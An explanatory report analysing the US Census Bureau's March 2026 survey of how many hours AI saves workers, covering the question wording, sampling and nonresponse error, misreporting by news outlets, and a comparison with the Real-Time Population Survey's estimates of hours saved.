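# How much time AI saves at work, according to the US Census Bureau's 2026 survey of workers

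## What did the Census Bureau ask, and what did workers answer?

In March 2026 the US Census Bureau asked American workers how much time artificial intelligence (AI) saves them. Of those who had used AI on the job in the previous week, 31% said that without it they would have needed one to two more hours to finish their work. A quarter said less than one hour, 30% said three hours or more, and 13% said AI had saved them no time or had made their work take longer. The workers estimated these savings themselves, and nobody timed their work. The figures come from *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, an article by Census Bureau survey statistician Renee Stepler published on 11 August 2026.

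The questions were part of the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS), which the Bureau runs every other month to get quick figures on jobs, food, housing, health and other subjects. The Census Bureau's press release *New Data Tables Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) gives the March sample as about 136,000 households and calls HTOPS an experimental product. According to the Bureau's *Household Pulse Survey* page, HTOPS grew out of the Household Pulse Survey, which the Bureau started in April 2020 to track the effects of the pandemic, and each round since March 2026 has had a fresh sample.

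### From the fieldwork to the August article

Federal agencies generally need clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before they survey the public. On 9 February 2026, the Census Bureau's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice in the government's official journal, announced that the agency would seek clearance for the March and May rounds. It gave 3 March as the approximate start date and allowed 30 days for public comment, which ran past that date. The application's supporting document, the Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement A*, summarises the one comment received and includes "use of artificial intelligence for work" in its list of topics. Fieldwork ran from 13 to 30 March, according to the Census Bureau's *March 2026 HTOPS Household Pulse* (2026).

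Publication took another four months and came in stages. On 25 June the Bureau released the public-use file, which contains anonymised individual answers that anyone can download and tabulate. The Census Bureau's *Tip Sheet Number 13* (2026) lists AI use at work among the file's subjects. Ready-made tables followed on 23 July, and Stepler's article on 11 August.

AI is easy to miss in the July tables, whose headings are arts, employment, food, health, housing, spending and transportation. It is also missing from the list of topics in the July press release. The public-use file is a better starting point for checking or extending the August figures.

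Each respondent answered about the week before they filled in the questionnaire, so "last week" refers to a few different weeks around March 2026. Even the most recent answers were 19 weeks old when news outlets reported the results in August. AI products change every few months, so the figures reported in August are best read as a description of early spring.

The Census Bureau asked OMB to clear the same topics for May as for March, so the May round should also have covered AI at work, and a second set of results may exist. Newsroom America, a site that republishes official announcements, lists a further HTOPS release on 12 November 2026, but its summary names employment, housing energy expenses, mental health and social connectedness and does not mention AI.

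### Who counts as an AI user at work

According to the Census Bureau, the survey defined AI as the "capability of computational systems to perform tasks typically associated with human intelligence", and mentioned learning, reasoning, problem-solving, perception and decision-making. The examples in the question were machine learning, natural language processing (software that handles ordinary human language), virtual agents and voice recognition.

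This definition is very broad. It covers a doctor who dictates notes to voice-recognition software and a clerk whose program sorts invoices by machine learning. Most recent research on AI at work deals with generative AI, a narrower category of tools, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images, code or other content on request. None of the Bureau's four examples is explicitly a generative product. Many respondents probably had chatbots in mind, since writing, summarising and coming up with ideas are typical uses of chatbots, but the published figures don't distinguish chatbot users from people who use dictation software.

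The definition was broad, but the Bureau asked about only 11 job tasks. Stepler named the most common ones: searching for information or technical help, writing, generating ideas, summarising or translating, and administrative work. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* lists the other six: data analysis, tutoring or training, customer support, writing code, medical care, and managing logistics or supply chains. A worker who uses AI only for another task, such as inspecting parts on a production line, may not have been able to report it.

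About 55% of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of the 11 tasks. The article's wording, "have used", gives no time period, so these "AI users at work" include people who tried a chatbot once last autumn as well as people who have one open all day.

"Worker" is also a broad term, if the Bureau kept the definition it used in October 2025. The questionnaire for that round, in the Census Bureau's *High-Frequency Surveys Program, Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*, defines a worker as anyone who did "ANY work for either pay or profit" in the last seven days. That includes the self-employed and people in a family business. A person who worked one Saturday shift counts as a worker just as a person who worked 60 hours does.

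The 55% is easy to confuse with a Census figure from an older round of HTOPS. The Bureau published that round's AI results in April 2026, two months before the March file came out. The Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) describes a sample of about 30,000 households in June 2025, with questions on AI use, opinions of AI and opting out of AI systems. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) gave the result as 57% of Americans.

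The 57% from June 2025 and the 55% from March 2026 come from different questions, so they don't show a decline. The June figure covers all adults, working or not, and counts anyone who said that someone in their household had used AI for any purpose in the past two months. It would include a retired man whose granddaughter lives with him and uses a chatbot for homework. In the same data, USAFacts found that 20.9% of respondents reported household use of AI as an assistant for work projects. That is closer in subject to the March question, but it still concerns households, so it can't be used to measure a change from June to March either.

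### Days of use and hours saved

The Bureau next asked the 55% who used AI at work how often they had used it in the last week. Of these, 24% said every day, 46% said at least one day but not every day, and 30% said not at all. Only the 70% who had used it in the last week, the "last-week users", were asked the question about time.

That question asked workers how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without AI. In this survey, "time saved" means the worker's answer. To answer, workers had to remember what they did last week and estimate how much longer it would have taken without AI. For example, an office manager who worked 40 hours might estimate that the same letters, schedules and reports would have taken 42 hours without a chatbot. Her time saved is two hours, which puts her in the 31%.

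The 42 hours in that example are the manager's estimate of a week she didn't work, which is the main reason for caution with every figure that follows. The question also assumes that she would have done the same work without the chatbot. If she wrote one of the reports only because the chatbot made it easy, a correct answer still includes the hours it would have taken without the chatbot, even though she would otherwise have skipped the report. A saving of two hours also doesn't mean that she went home two hours early or got more done. The Bureau did not ask about output, so the answers don't measure labour productivity, which is output per hour worked.

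Stepler paraphrased the question without printing it, and that paraphrase is the best available guide to the wording. The Census Bureau told OMB that the proposed questionnaires were in Attachment A, but the same document's list of attachments describes Attachment A as the questionnaires for September, October and December, which are the 2025 rounds. The employment questions in that older questionnaire do not cover AI.

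The article doesn't say whether respondents typed in a number or picked from a list. Its categories jump from "one to two hours" to "three to four hours", with no obvious place for somebody who saved two and a half, so respondents probably chose from a list or answered in whole hours. The article also doesn't say whether the question told people to subtract the time they spent writing prompts and checking the results. The Bureau seems to have wanted the net effect, since people could answer that work took longer with AI. But a respondent could easily forget to subtract the half hour spent correcting a bad summary.

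The hours are most naturally read as hours per week, although the paraphrase also leaves out the words "per week". The Bureau put the question to people who had used AI in the last week, right after asking how many days that week they had used it, and it asked about finishing "their work" rather than a single task.

The answer options limit what such a question can measure. In June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposed AI questions for the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households behind the official unemployment rate. One, similar to the Bureau's, asks workers how many more hours a week the same work would take them without generative AI. The options run from "less than 1 hour" to "4 or more hours", so a worker who saved no time would presumably have to choose "less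 than 1 hour", and one who lost time would have no suitable option.

The Bureau's version is clearly better on this point. Thirteen per cent of workers who had used AI in the last week reported saving no time or losing time, and under the other format many of them would have been counted as saving a little.

The Foundation for American Innovation's questionnaire has two things that the Bureau's question seems to lack. Its introduction names products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, so respondents would know what kind of AI to think about. It also includes a question on how many hours the person works in a typical week, just before the question on savings. A statistician can then calculate the share of work hours saved by dividing the hours saved by all workers, counting non-users as zero, by the total hours worked. The employment questions in the October 2025 HTOPS don't cover hours worked.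 If the March questionnaire didn't either, calculating that share from the Bureau's survey would require hours from another source.

### The answers, and the share of workers behind them

The Census Bureau published the answers as shares of workers who had used AI in the previous week. The right-hand column of the table below converts these shares into the number of people per 1,000 workers.

| Additional hours needed without AI | Share of last-week users | Out of 1,000 workers |
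|---|---|---|
| Less than one hour | 25% | 96 |
| One to two hours | 31% | 119 |
| Three to four hours | 15% | 58 |
| More than four hours | 15% | 58 |
| None: AI saved no time | 10% | 39 |
| AI took extra time | 3% | 12 |
| Did not use AI at work last week | not asked | 615 |

The shares add up to 99%, a gap that rounding would explain.

Of every 1,000 workers, 550 have used AI for at least one of the 11 tasks, and 70% of those 550, or 385 people, used it in the last week. The middle column gives percentages of these 385, who make up 38.5% of all workers. The 31% who saved one to two hours are therefore about 119 people, or about 12% of all workers. The Bureau rounded its percentages to whole numbers, which could change the 12% by less than half a point in either direction.

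Of the 615 workers who did not use AI that week, 450 answered no for all 11 tasks. The other 165 had used AI at work at some other time.

Stepler's headline describes 31% of last-week users as "about a third," which is slightly generous. Among last-week users, 86% said AI had saved them some time that week, from a few minutes to more than four hours. They make up 33% of all workers. Only about one in nine workers reported saving three hours or more.

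Among workers who had used AI in the last week, the median answer was a saving of one to two hours, since 38% reported less than that, including any who lost time, and 30% reported more. The median across all workers was zero when non-users were counted as saving no time.

The top group, "more than four hours," is the hardest to interpret because it has no upper limit. It could include people who saved five hours and people who saved 20. It is also as large as the three-to-four-hour group, so anyone who uses the table to estimate total hours saved has to guess how much this group saved, and the guess will greatly affect the result.

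### How the result changed in the retelling

Stepler's full headline ends with "Completed Tasks One to Two Hours Faster", so a reader who stops there will reasonably conclude that AI takes an hour or two off a task. A line further down the page repeats the idea and leaves out the reference to the last week. According to that line, about a third of workers who used AI at work said it cut one or two hours "from their tasks". The body of the article describes the question correctly, but the Bureau's wording that people are most likely to see and repeat is wrong.

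CBS News reported that AI cuts the time workers need for "a given assignment" by one to two hours, and later wrote of three hours "per task". Newsroom America, which gave the Bureau as its source, wrote on the day of release that a third of workers reported savings of one to two hours per task. Both were wrong, because the survey found savings of one to two hours per week. At one to two hours per assignment, someone who uses AI for one assignment a day, five days a week, would save five to ten hours a week, and the gap grows with more assignments.

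Both outlets also applied the time-saving figures to the wrong group of workers. CBS News wrote that about 55% of workers use AI on the job and that about a third "of those" save one to two hours. That would be 17% of all workers (31% of 55%). The correct figure is 12%, because the 31% is a share of the 38.5% who had used AI at work in the week the question was about. The present tense "use" is also misleading, because the 55% are workers who have used AI at work at some point.

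Further down, CBS News turned "three to four hours" into three hours and "more than four hours" into four. This understates the time saved by the heaviest users, whereas "per task" overstates savings, and it sets an upper limit on a group that has none. A national total calculated from the CBS version would contain several errors that would not cancel out.

The same report leaves out the 10% who saved no time and the 3% who needed extra time. It does warn that new technology can add hours at first, and cites Massachusetts Institute of Technology research on AI in manufacturing, where productivity fell before it rose. The workers' own survey answers were more direct evidence of this. CBS News also called the survey weekly. The Census Bureau says it collects HTOPS data every other month, and the February notice in the official journal gives the frequency as monthly, but no document about the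 March round describes it as weekly.

Route Fifty, a trade publication for state and local government, reported the survey accurately from the same article. Its piece, *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count*, said the question covered only workers who had used AI in the previous week, copied the brackets correctly, included the 13% with no gain, and gave the schedule as every two months. Its only notable omission is the quarter of these workers who saved less than an hour, the second-largest group in the survey.

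## How reliable is the survey behind the figures?

Chance error in the 31% is probably only about two percentage points either way. Non-response is the larger risk. The Census Bureau expected only one household in ten to fill in the questionnaire, and the people who did may use AI more or less than those who didn't.

### How the Bureau chose and contacted households

The Bureau drew its sample from the Master Address File, its list of housing units in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The Bureau's *Supporting Statement B* for the March and May rounds describes a "stratified systematic sample". Staff sort the addresses into groups, or strata, within each of the four Census regions, using demographic data the Bureau already holds. They then select addresses at regular intervals within each group, so the sample includes addresses from every group.

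The Bureau also expected some groups to respond more readily than others. It reduced the sample from groups that had high response rates in earlier surveys, so the remaining groups received more than their share of letters.

The Bureau set the sample size by calculating the minimum needed for each region and each of the ten largest metropolitan areas, assuming that 10% of addresses would respond. This came to 135,645 addresses, from which it expected about 13,564 responses.

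The Bureau planned to send each address up to three letters with a log-in code for a roughly 20-minute online questionnaire. People without internet access could phone in, and staff called a limited number of households that seemed unlikely to respond. Answering was voluntary and unpaid, though the Bureau had paid respondents in 2025. The Bureau planned to allow about a month for answers, but OMB didn't approve the round until 12 March. Fieldwork began the next day and lasted 18 days.

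The main strength of this design is that nobody could volunteer for the survey, so AI enthusiasts couldn't sign up to promote the technology. AI at work was also one of about 18 topics, including infant formula, vaccines and trust in institutions, so probably few people answered or refused because of it.

### How many people answered

The figure of 13,564 is the planned number. The Bureau normally reports the number it achieved in a "source and accuracy statement" for each data release, but neither Stepler's article nor the July press release gives that number for March.

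Low response to an earlier round of the survey is a reason for caution. According to the Census Bureau's *Source of the Data and Accuracy of the Household Pulse Survey*, the Bureau invited 105,001 households to join a panel and 17,917 agreed. Of those, 6,740 answered the February 2025 questionnaire, or 6.4% of the households first invited. The Bureau acknowledged that response was lower than it had anticipated.

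People could drop out of that survey at two stages but out of the March 2026 survey at only one, so the 6.4% response rate is a reasonable pessimistic case for March rather than a forecast. At that rate, the March survey would have received about 8,700 responses.

### Sampling error

Sampling error arises because the Bureau heard from only some households. A second sample, drawn the same way on the same day, would have given a figure slightly different from 31%. The Bureau describes this error with 90% intervals, which means that if it drew many samples, about 90% of their intervals would contain the true value. Each interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Many pollsters use 95% intervals, which are about a fifth wider.

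The margin of error depends on how many people answered the question about hours, a number that has to be estimated. If the Bureau got its 13,564 answers and 60% came from workers, about 8,100 workers took part. Workers who used AI in the last week make up 38.5% of all workers, which gives about 3,100 people. Under simple random sampling, the standard error of a 31% share is the square root of 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 3,100, or 0.83 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of 1.4 points.

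HTOPS isn't a simple random sample, however. Some respondents represent many more people than others, so a few heavily weighted answers can move the total. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the "design effect", the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. With a design effect of 2, 3,100 answers are only as precise as 1,550 from a simple random sample, and the margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of 2.

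| Assumed response | Last-week users | Simple random sample | Design effect of 2 | Design effect of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as planned | about 3,100 | ±1.4 points | ±1.9 points | ±2.7 points |
| 6.4%, as in February 2025 | about 2,000 | ±1.7 points | ±2.4 points | ±3.4 points |

These 90% margins of error for the 31% figure are illustrative and use assumed response rates and design effects. A design effect of 2 seems plausible for a survey with weights this uneven, and 4 is pessimistic.

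The main pattern holds even in the table's worst case, with 2,000 answers and a design effect of 4. Chance would still not easily produce the six-point gap between the 31% who saved one to two hours and the 25% who saved less than one hour. The gap between the 15% who saved more than four hours and the 13% who saved nothing or lost time is too small to rely on. The 3% who said AI took extra time would be about 93 people out of 3,100, too few to divide further by job or age.

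Official standard errors would be better than these assumptions. The Census Bureau's *June 2025 HTOPS Household Pulse* (2026) has standard-error tables on AI, but the equivalent page for March 2026 does not. Stepler wrote that she had tested her comparisons, such as those between men and women, at the 90% level, but she gave no margins of error.

Anyone with replicate weights, which are alternative sets of survey weights, can calculate a margin of error from the public-use file. The Bureau made 80 sets for the February 2025 round. An analyst calculates the 31% figure with the main weights and again with each of the 80 sets, then squares the 80 differences from the main result, adds them up and multiplies the sum by 4/80. The square root of that number is the standard error. If the March file includes replicate weights, margins calculated this way would replace the whole table above.

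### Why weights can repair only part of the non-response

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not non-response bias, which arises when people who answer differ from people who don't. This bias equals the share who didn't answer multiplied by the difference between the two groups. Suppose 55% of workers in the 10% of households that answered had used AI on the job, compared with 50% in the other 90% of households. The true figure would be 50.5%, so the survey's estimate would be 4.5 points too high. The sampling margin on the 55%, with about 8,100 workers and a design effect of 2, is only 1.3 points.

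A low response rate doesn't prove that the figures are wrong. If respondents and nonrespondents use AI equally, nonresponse doesn't bias the figures, whatever the response rate. But researchers can't check this from the survey alone, because it has no answers from nonrespondents.

The Bureau weights the answers to account for households that didn't respond. Its 2025 statement describes the steps, and the plan for March 2026 follows the same outline. Each sampled address initially represents about 1,090 addresses on average, if the 135,645 letters represent the 147.7 million housing units on the 2023 list. The Bureau then spreads the weight of households that didn't answer over those that did. At a 10% response rate, each answering household would represent about 10,900 addresses on average.

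The Bureau then adjusts the weights so that their total matches the number of occupied homes. It also multiplies each weight by the number of adults in the household, so one person's answers represent every adult there. If the adult who opens official letters also tends to be the one with a desk job, this multiplication preserves the resulting bias.

The last step is "raking". The Bureau adjusts the weights repeatedly until the respondents resemble the adult population in education by age and sex, and in race and Hispanic origin by age and sex. The effect is large, as the February 2025 figures in the table below show. A value of 1.00 means that a group's weighted answers add up to its true size in the population.

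| Group | Before raking | After raking |
|---|---|---|
| Age 18–24 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Age 25–29 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Age 30–34 | 0.73 | 1.39 |
| Age 65 and over | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| No high-school diploma | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| High-school diploma | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 1.59 | 1.00 |

Before raking, graduates had 59% more weight in the survey than they should have, and people whose education ended with a high-school diploma had less than half the weight they should have. This matters for the AI figures because in March 2026, 46% of workers with a degree had used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, against 16% of those with a high-school education or less. The published figure for all workers is 31%. If the March respondents were as skewed towards graduates as those of February 2025, the figure without raking would have been roughly 37%, an error that weighting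 mostly corrects.

Raking did much less to correct the shortage of young adults. Afterward, people aged 18 to 24 still counted for only 39% of their true number, while people aged 30 to 34 counted for 139%. So few young people had answered that the Bureau had to merge them with older groups, and respondents in their early thirties partly took their place. The March 2026 sample was new and should have produced about twice as many answers, so the problem may have shrunk. Stepler's youngest group, 18 to 49, is too wide to show whether it did.

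The weighting adjustments described in the 2025 statement do not use occupation. A marketing manager who uses a chatbot all day and a nurse who works nights could both be 40-year-old women with bachelor's degrees. If people like the manager are more likely to answer an online questionnaire, the survey will overstate AI use, and adjusting for age, sex, race or education will not correct this.

The survey could also understate AI use. Heavy users may be too busy to spend 20 minutes answering government questions, and some of the missing young workers may use AI constantly. Overstatement seems somewhat more likely, since people who are comfortable with an online form are probably also more comfortable with a chatbot, but the Bureau has published nothing about March that would test this.

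Non-response affects the hours figures in two ways, because it influences both who counts as a last-week user and which of those users answer the question about hours. Some people also skip questions or stop partway, and the Bureau still counts their questionnaires as responses if they contain enough answers. The number of people behind the hours figures may therefore be lower than 3,100. In its ready-made tables for 2025, the Bureau put missing answers in a "did not report" category and suggested leaving them out of percentages unless better information was available. Anyone who tabulates the March file will also have to decide how to treat missing answers.

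The Census Bureau describes HTOPS as "experimental", and in its application to OMB it warned that experimental data "may not meet all of our quality standards".

### Why the survey can't show a trend yet

Measuring a trend requires at least two rounds with the same question and comparable samples. Throughout 2025, HTOPS used the same panel of households, according to the Census Bureau's *Household Pulse Survey Data Tables*. It began using fresh samples only in March 2026.

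A panel is good at measuring change because it shows whether the same person started using AI between rounds. But members drop out, and those who stay may be unusual. The Bureau gave this as one reason for the switch, and faster publication as another. Publication did speed up, from ten months for the June 2025 results to about three for the March 2026 file.

The survey round of 16 to 25 June 2025 asked about AI but not about hours saved. In that round, 57% of adults reported AI use in their household. According to a USAFacts chart, 42% of those adults said AI had made them more productive, which is about 24% of all adults. However, USAFacts also reported the 42% as a share of respondents.

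This 42% isn't comparable with the 86% who said in March 2026 that AI had saved them time, so the two figures don't show that the benefits doubled in nine months. The March group had all used AI at work within the past week, while the June question covered anyone in the household and any purpose. The June question also asked about feeling more productive, which is different from saving half an hour.

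It is still unclear whether later rounds repeated the hours question. The May round is the most likely to have done so, because its planned topics were the same as March's. In June the Bureau announced plans for further rounds in July, September and November. The data released on 12 November were collected between 9 September and 12 October, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New HTOPS Data on Employment, Housing and Mental Health* (2026). The Census Bureau doesn't name AI in its own description of the release either, but it mentions "other topics".

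The omission is weak evidence, since the July announcement of the March tables didn't mention AI either. But the Bureau did mention AI when it released the March file in June, and the November release also included a file. The variable list in the September file would settle the question. For now, March 2026 is the only round with reported figures on hours saved.

Even if the September survey included the question, comparing its results with March's would take some care. The Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement B* for the later rounds describes an experiment that randomly split the September sample between three ways of logging in. Two of them involved giving an email address or phone number to receive a one-time code, which may have put some people off. Fieldwork also lasted 34 days, nearly twice as long as in March, which gave reluctant households more time to answer.

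Comparing two independent samples also means that sampling error in both affects the result. If each round had 3,100 people who had used AI in the last week, and the design effect were 2, the margin of error on a change from 31% would be about 2.7 points, so a rise to 33% could easily be due to chance.

### What better federal data would need

The obvious improvement is to ask the same questions, in the same words, in a survey that already measures work and pay. In June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation proposed adding three monthly questions to the Current Population Survey, asking whether a person had used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether the employer provided it. The answers would be recorded alongside the same person's employment, hours and earnings, and monthly data would show a trend within a year.

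The question about hours saved would go into a longer annual supplement, so even this plan would produce only one estimate a year. The think tank expects that estimate to be noisy, and too few people take part for reliable figures on small occupations. Non-response would also remain a problem, and Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, notes that response to the Current Population Survey has fallen over the past decade.

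Another federal survey is closer to adding AI questions. In July the Bureau of Labor Statistics invited comments, through *Proposed Information Collection ATUS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions* (2026), on a module for the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for everything they did over 24 hours. According to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026), the module should run for two years from January 2027, though in July it still needed approval from the Office of Management and Budget. The agency wants to know who uses AI, for which tasks, and how its use relates to time spent on work, home, education and leisure activities.

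The stated aims don't include measuring hours saved, and that may be an advantage. A diary records the day a person had, so it doesn't depend on guesses about what the day would have been like without AI. Researchers could see whether AI users work shorter days than other people in similar jobs, but they would still have to work out whether AI was the reason.

Employers' records could instead show what happens to workers after they or their firms take up AI. Employers report wages to state agencies every quarter, and the Census Bureau combines the reports in a programme called Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics, which can follow workers from one job to the next. Beech points out that the Bureau hasn't linked these records to its surveys of businesses' AI use, although it holds both. If it did, researchers could compare pay and staffing at firms before and after they adopted AI.

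The Census Bureau noted in its June announcement that it can link HTOPS answers to administrative records because it draws the sample from the Master Address File. The Bureau could, for example, follow the earnings of workers who reported saving three hours or more and compare them with those of similar workers who reported saving nothing. If about 3,100 people who had used AI in the previous week answered in March, the first group has about 930 people. That is enough for a rough overall comparison, but not for one within each occupation.

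The wage records also have gaps. They include a worker's industry but not occupation, and most states don't collect hours worked, so researchers can't tell a pay cut from a shorter week. The Foundation for American Innovation wants states to add occupation, hours and place of work, and a growing number have already expanded their records. The federal government can't just order the rest to do the same, because the states run the system, but Congress could pass legislation or pay for the upgrade.

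Even with complete records, researchers could not tell whether AI had caused a change in pay or staffing. Firms often adopt AI while they are expanding or reorganising, and either can change pay and staffing on its own. Researchers would still need a comparison group of similar firms or workers without AI tools.

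## How many hours does this add up to, and do other surveys agree?

The Census answers imply that AI saved a little over 2% of all the hours Americans worked in a week of March 2026, or just under an hour per worker. The Census Bureau hasn't published an average, so this is an estimate from its published shares, which are consistent with anything from 1.9% to 2.9%. A quarterly American survey with a nearly identical question gives 2.2%. The European Central Bank (ECB) found a much larger saving in the euro area, 3.8% of working hours.

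### Turning the answers into an average

Respondents answered in ranges, so to add up the hours we can replace each range with its midpoint, which is half an hour for "less than one hour", 1.5 hours for "one to two" and 3.5 hours for "three to four". Workers who said AI saved them no time count as zero. The Bureau gave no amount for the 3% whose work took longer with AI, so counting them as losing one hour each is a guess. "More than four hours" has no midpoint, so we call its average T for now.

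Multiplying each number by the share of last-week users who gave that answer, and adding up the results, gives the average hours saved per last-week user:

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 1.5 + 0.15 × 3.5 + 0.15 × T + 0.10 × 0 − 0.03 × 1 = 1.085 + 0.15T

If the top group saved eight hours on average, for example, a worker who used AI that week saved 2.3 hours.

Workers who used AI in the last week make up 38.5% of the workforce, and everyone else saved no time with it that week, so the average time saved across all workers is 0.385 times the average per user. Dividing that by the average working week in hours gives the share of work hours saved. The Bureau's article doesn't give hours worked, so this calculation uses an assumed 38-hour week.

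| Average saving in the "more than four hours" group (T) | Hours saved per last-week user | Hours saved per worker | Share of work hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.9% |
| 8 hours | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.3% |
| 12 hours | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.9% |

In the middle row, the average worker saves 53 minutes a week, or less than 11 minutes a day over five days. For 1,000 workers, that adds up to 880 hours a week, about as many as 23 people work. But few workers save close to the average amount. About two-thirds saved nothing or lost time, and roughly one in 17 saved more than four hours.

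### Why the top group matters so much

The rows of the table differ only in T, the one number that can't be taken from the survey. In the middle row, the 15% of last-week users in the top group account for just over half of the hours saved. Raising T from five to 12 adds more than an hour to the average time saved per user.

The other assumptions matter less. If every worker in the three closed ranges had saved the least their range allows, such as one hour for "one to two hours", the average per user would fall by 0.36 hours. It would rise by the same amount if they had all saved the most. Assuming a 36-hour working week would raise the middle estimate from 2.3% to 2.4%, and assuming a 40-hour week would lower it to 2.2%. Non-response could matter somewhat more. If AI users were more likely to answer the survey and the true share of last-week users was 35%, the middle estimate would be 2.1%.

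The survey answers allow a rough estimate of T. Thirty per cent of people who had used AI in the last week saved three hours or more, and half of those saved more than four. If people answered in whole hours, "more than four" means five or more, so half as many users saved at least five hours as saved at least three. If the share kept halving with every two additional hours, the top group would average about 7.4 hours, and AI would have saved 2.2% of work hours.

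In reality, the number of people may not fall so steadily as the hours saved increase. A few programmers who each report 20 or 30 hours would pull the average up, so an average of 12 hours is worth including. An average of five hours is close to the minimum because, if people answered in whole hours, everyone in the group would have to have saved exactly five.

### A second American survey with almost the same question

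The best check on these figures is the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have used to track generative AI since August 2024. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that each quarterly round surveys about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64, roughly 3,500 of whom have jobs. If 39% of those workers used generative AI for work in the previous week, as in the latest round, the answers on hours saved come from about 1,400 people. The Census survey probably had about twice as many.

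The Census Bureau picked addresses at random and did not pay respondents. Qualtrics, which runs the RPS online, instead invites people from a panel of about 15 million who signed up to take surveys. They can receive roughly $1.65 to $2.75 for each completed questionnaire, which is 30% to 50% of the $5.50 paid for it.

People who take surveys online for money may well use AI more than other people do. To limit this problem, Bick, Blandin and Deming set targets for characteristics such as age, sex, education and income, then weight the answers to match official employment data. Their weights also include occupation, which the Census Bureau's 2025 weighting left out. In the online appendix to their main paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they explain how they screen for careless answers. They drop anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time or won't promise to give their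 best answers, and Qualtrics staff remove roughly another 10% of responses because they look suspicious.

The RPS agrees closely with government surveys on earnings, hours worked, industry and working from home, none of which the researchers used to choose the sample. Its figure for ChatGPT use is also close to that of a survey that drew addresses at random and included people without internet access. In December 2024 the researchers put some of their AI questions into another online survey, run by a different company, and 34.1% of its respondents used ChatGPT, compared with 32.3% in the RPS. These comparisons test who the respondents are and which tools they use, but not how many hours they say they save.

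The question about hours first reminds workers how long they said they worked last week, then asks them to imagine that week without generative AI and say how many additional hours they would have needed "to complete the same amount of work". The full wording is in the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a blog post by the same three economists. The wording is so similar to the Census question that the Bureau may have based its question on this one.

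The economists divide each user's reported saving by the hours that person worked in the same week. The RPS records those hours, so they don't have to assume a standard working week. In November 2024, the average saving was 5.4% of a user's hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. With non-users counted as saving no time, the saving was 1.4% of all work hours.

### The trend since 2024

Bick, Blandin and Deming now publish quarterly figures for the share of hours saved on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database. The table shows their series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, rounded to one decimal place.

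| Quarter | Share of work hours saved, RPS |
|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.4% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.6% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.2% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.2% |

The share grew by about half in 18 months, though it dipped slightly in the third quarter of 2025 and barely changed between the last two rounds. Each round had about 1,400 users or fewer, so changes of a tenth of a percentage point could easily be due to chance.

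Almost all of the growth in hours saved seems to have come from new users. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed adults in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Dividing the 2.17% of hours saved in the latest quarter by 39.2% gives 5.5% of hours per user, almost the same as the 5.4% of November 2024. This assumes that users work about as many hours as other people. Those who started in 2024 could have increased their savings since then without raising the average, because newer users may save less.

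A small change to the questionnaire also affected the RPS results. Until August 2025, the survey first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and only those who said yes were asked about using it. That month, the researchers randomly assigned some respondents to a version that asked about use first. In the old version, 79.6% had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the new one. Bick and colleagues suspect that some people said no to get fewer questions. They reweighted the 2024 answers to correct for this, which raised reported use by five to six percentage points. Without the correction, growth since 2024 would look faster than it was.

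### How close is the match?

The Census Bureau surveyed workers in March 2026, between the February and May rounds of the RPS. Both RPS rounds estimated that AI saved 2.2% of work hours. The Census answers give the same figure if the top group saved about seven hours on average. The shares of workers who used AI in the previous week are also close, at 38.5% in the Census survey and 39.2% in the RPS.

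Some of this agreement is probably luck, because two differences between the surveys may roughly cancel out. The Census definition of AI includes voice recognition and other older software, which should raise its count of users above that of the RPS. But the Census survey has no upper age limit, while the RPS stops at 64, and older workers appear to use AI less. Among people who use AI at work, the Census Bureau found that 26% of those aged 18 to 49 used it daily in the last week, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over.

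The RPS also has an open top bracket, and the economists don't state in their blog post what number they used for it. Their published results suggest it was about four hours. In November 2024, 33.0% of users reported saving an hour or less, 26.4% two hours, 20.1% three hours and 20.5% four hours or more. If the first group saved 45 minutes on average, the lower three groups contribute about 1.4 hours to the overall average of 2.2. That leaves 0.8 hours for the top fifth of users, or about four hours each.

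The RPS estimate is conservative because it uses a low number for the top bracket. If users in that bracket had saved six hours on average, the overall saving per user in November 2024 would have been 2.6 hours instead of 2.2.

It also means the fairest comparison uses a low T for the Census survey. With five hours for the top group, the Census answers come to 1.9% of work hours, a little below the RPS. The answer options may explain part of the remaining gap. The RPS, like the Foundation for American Innovation's proposed question, seems to have no option below "less than 1 additional hour". If the 13% of Census users who saved nothing or lost time were also counted as saving half an hour, the Census result would rise to 2.0%.

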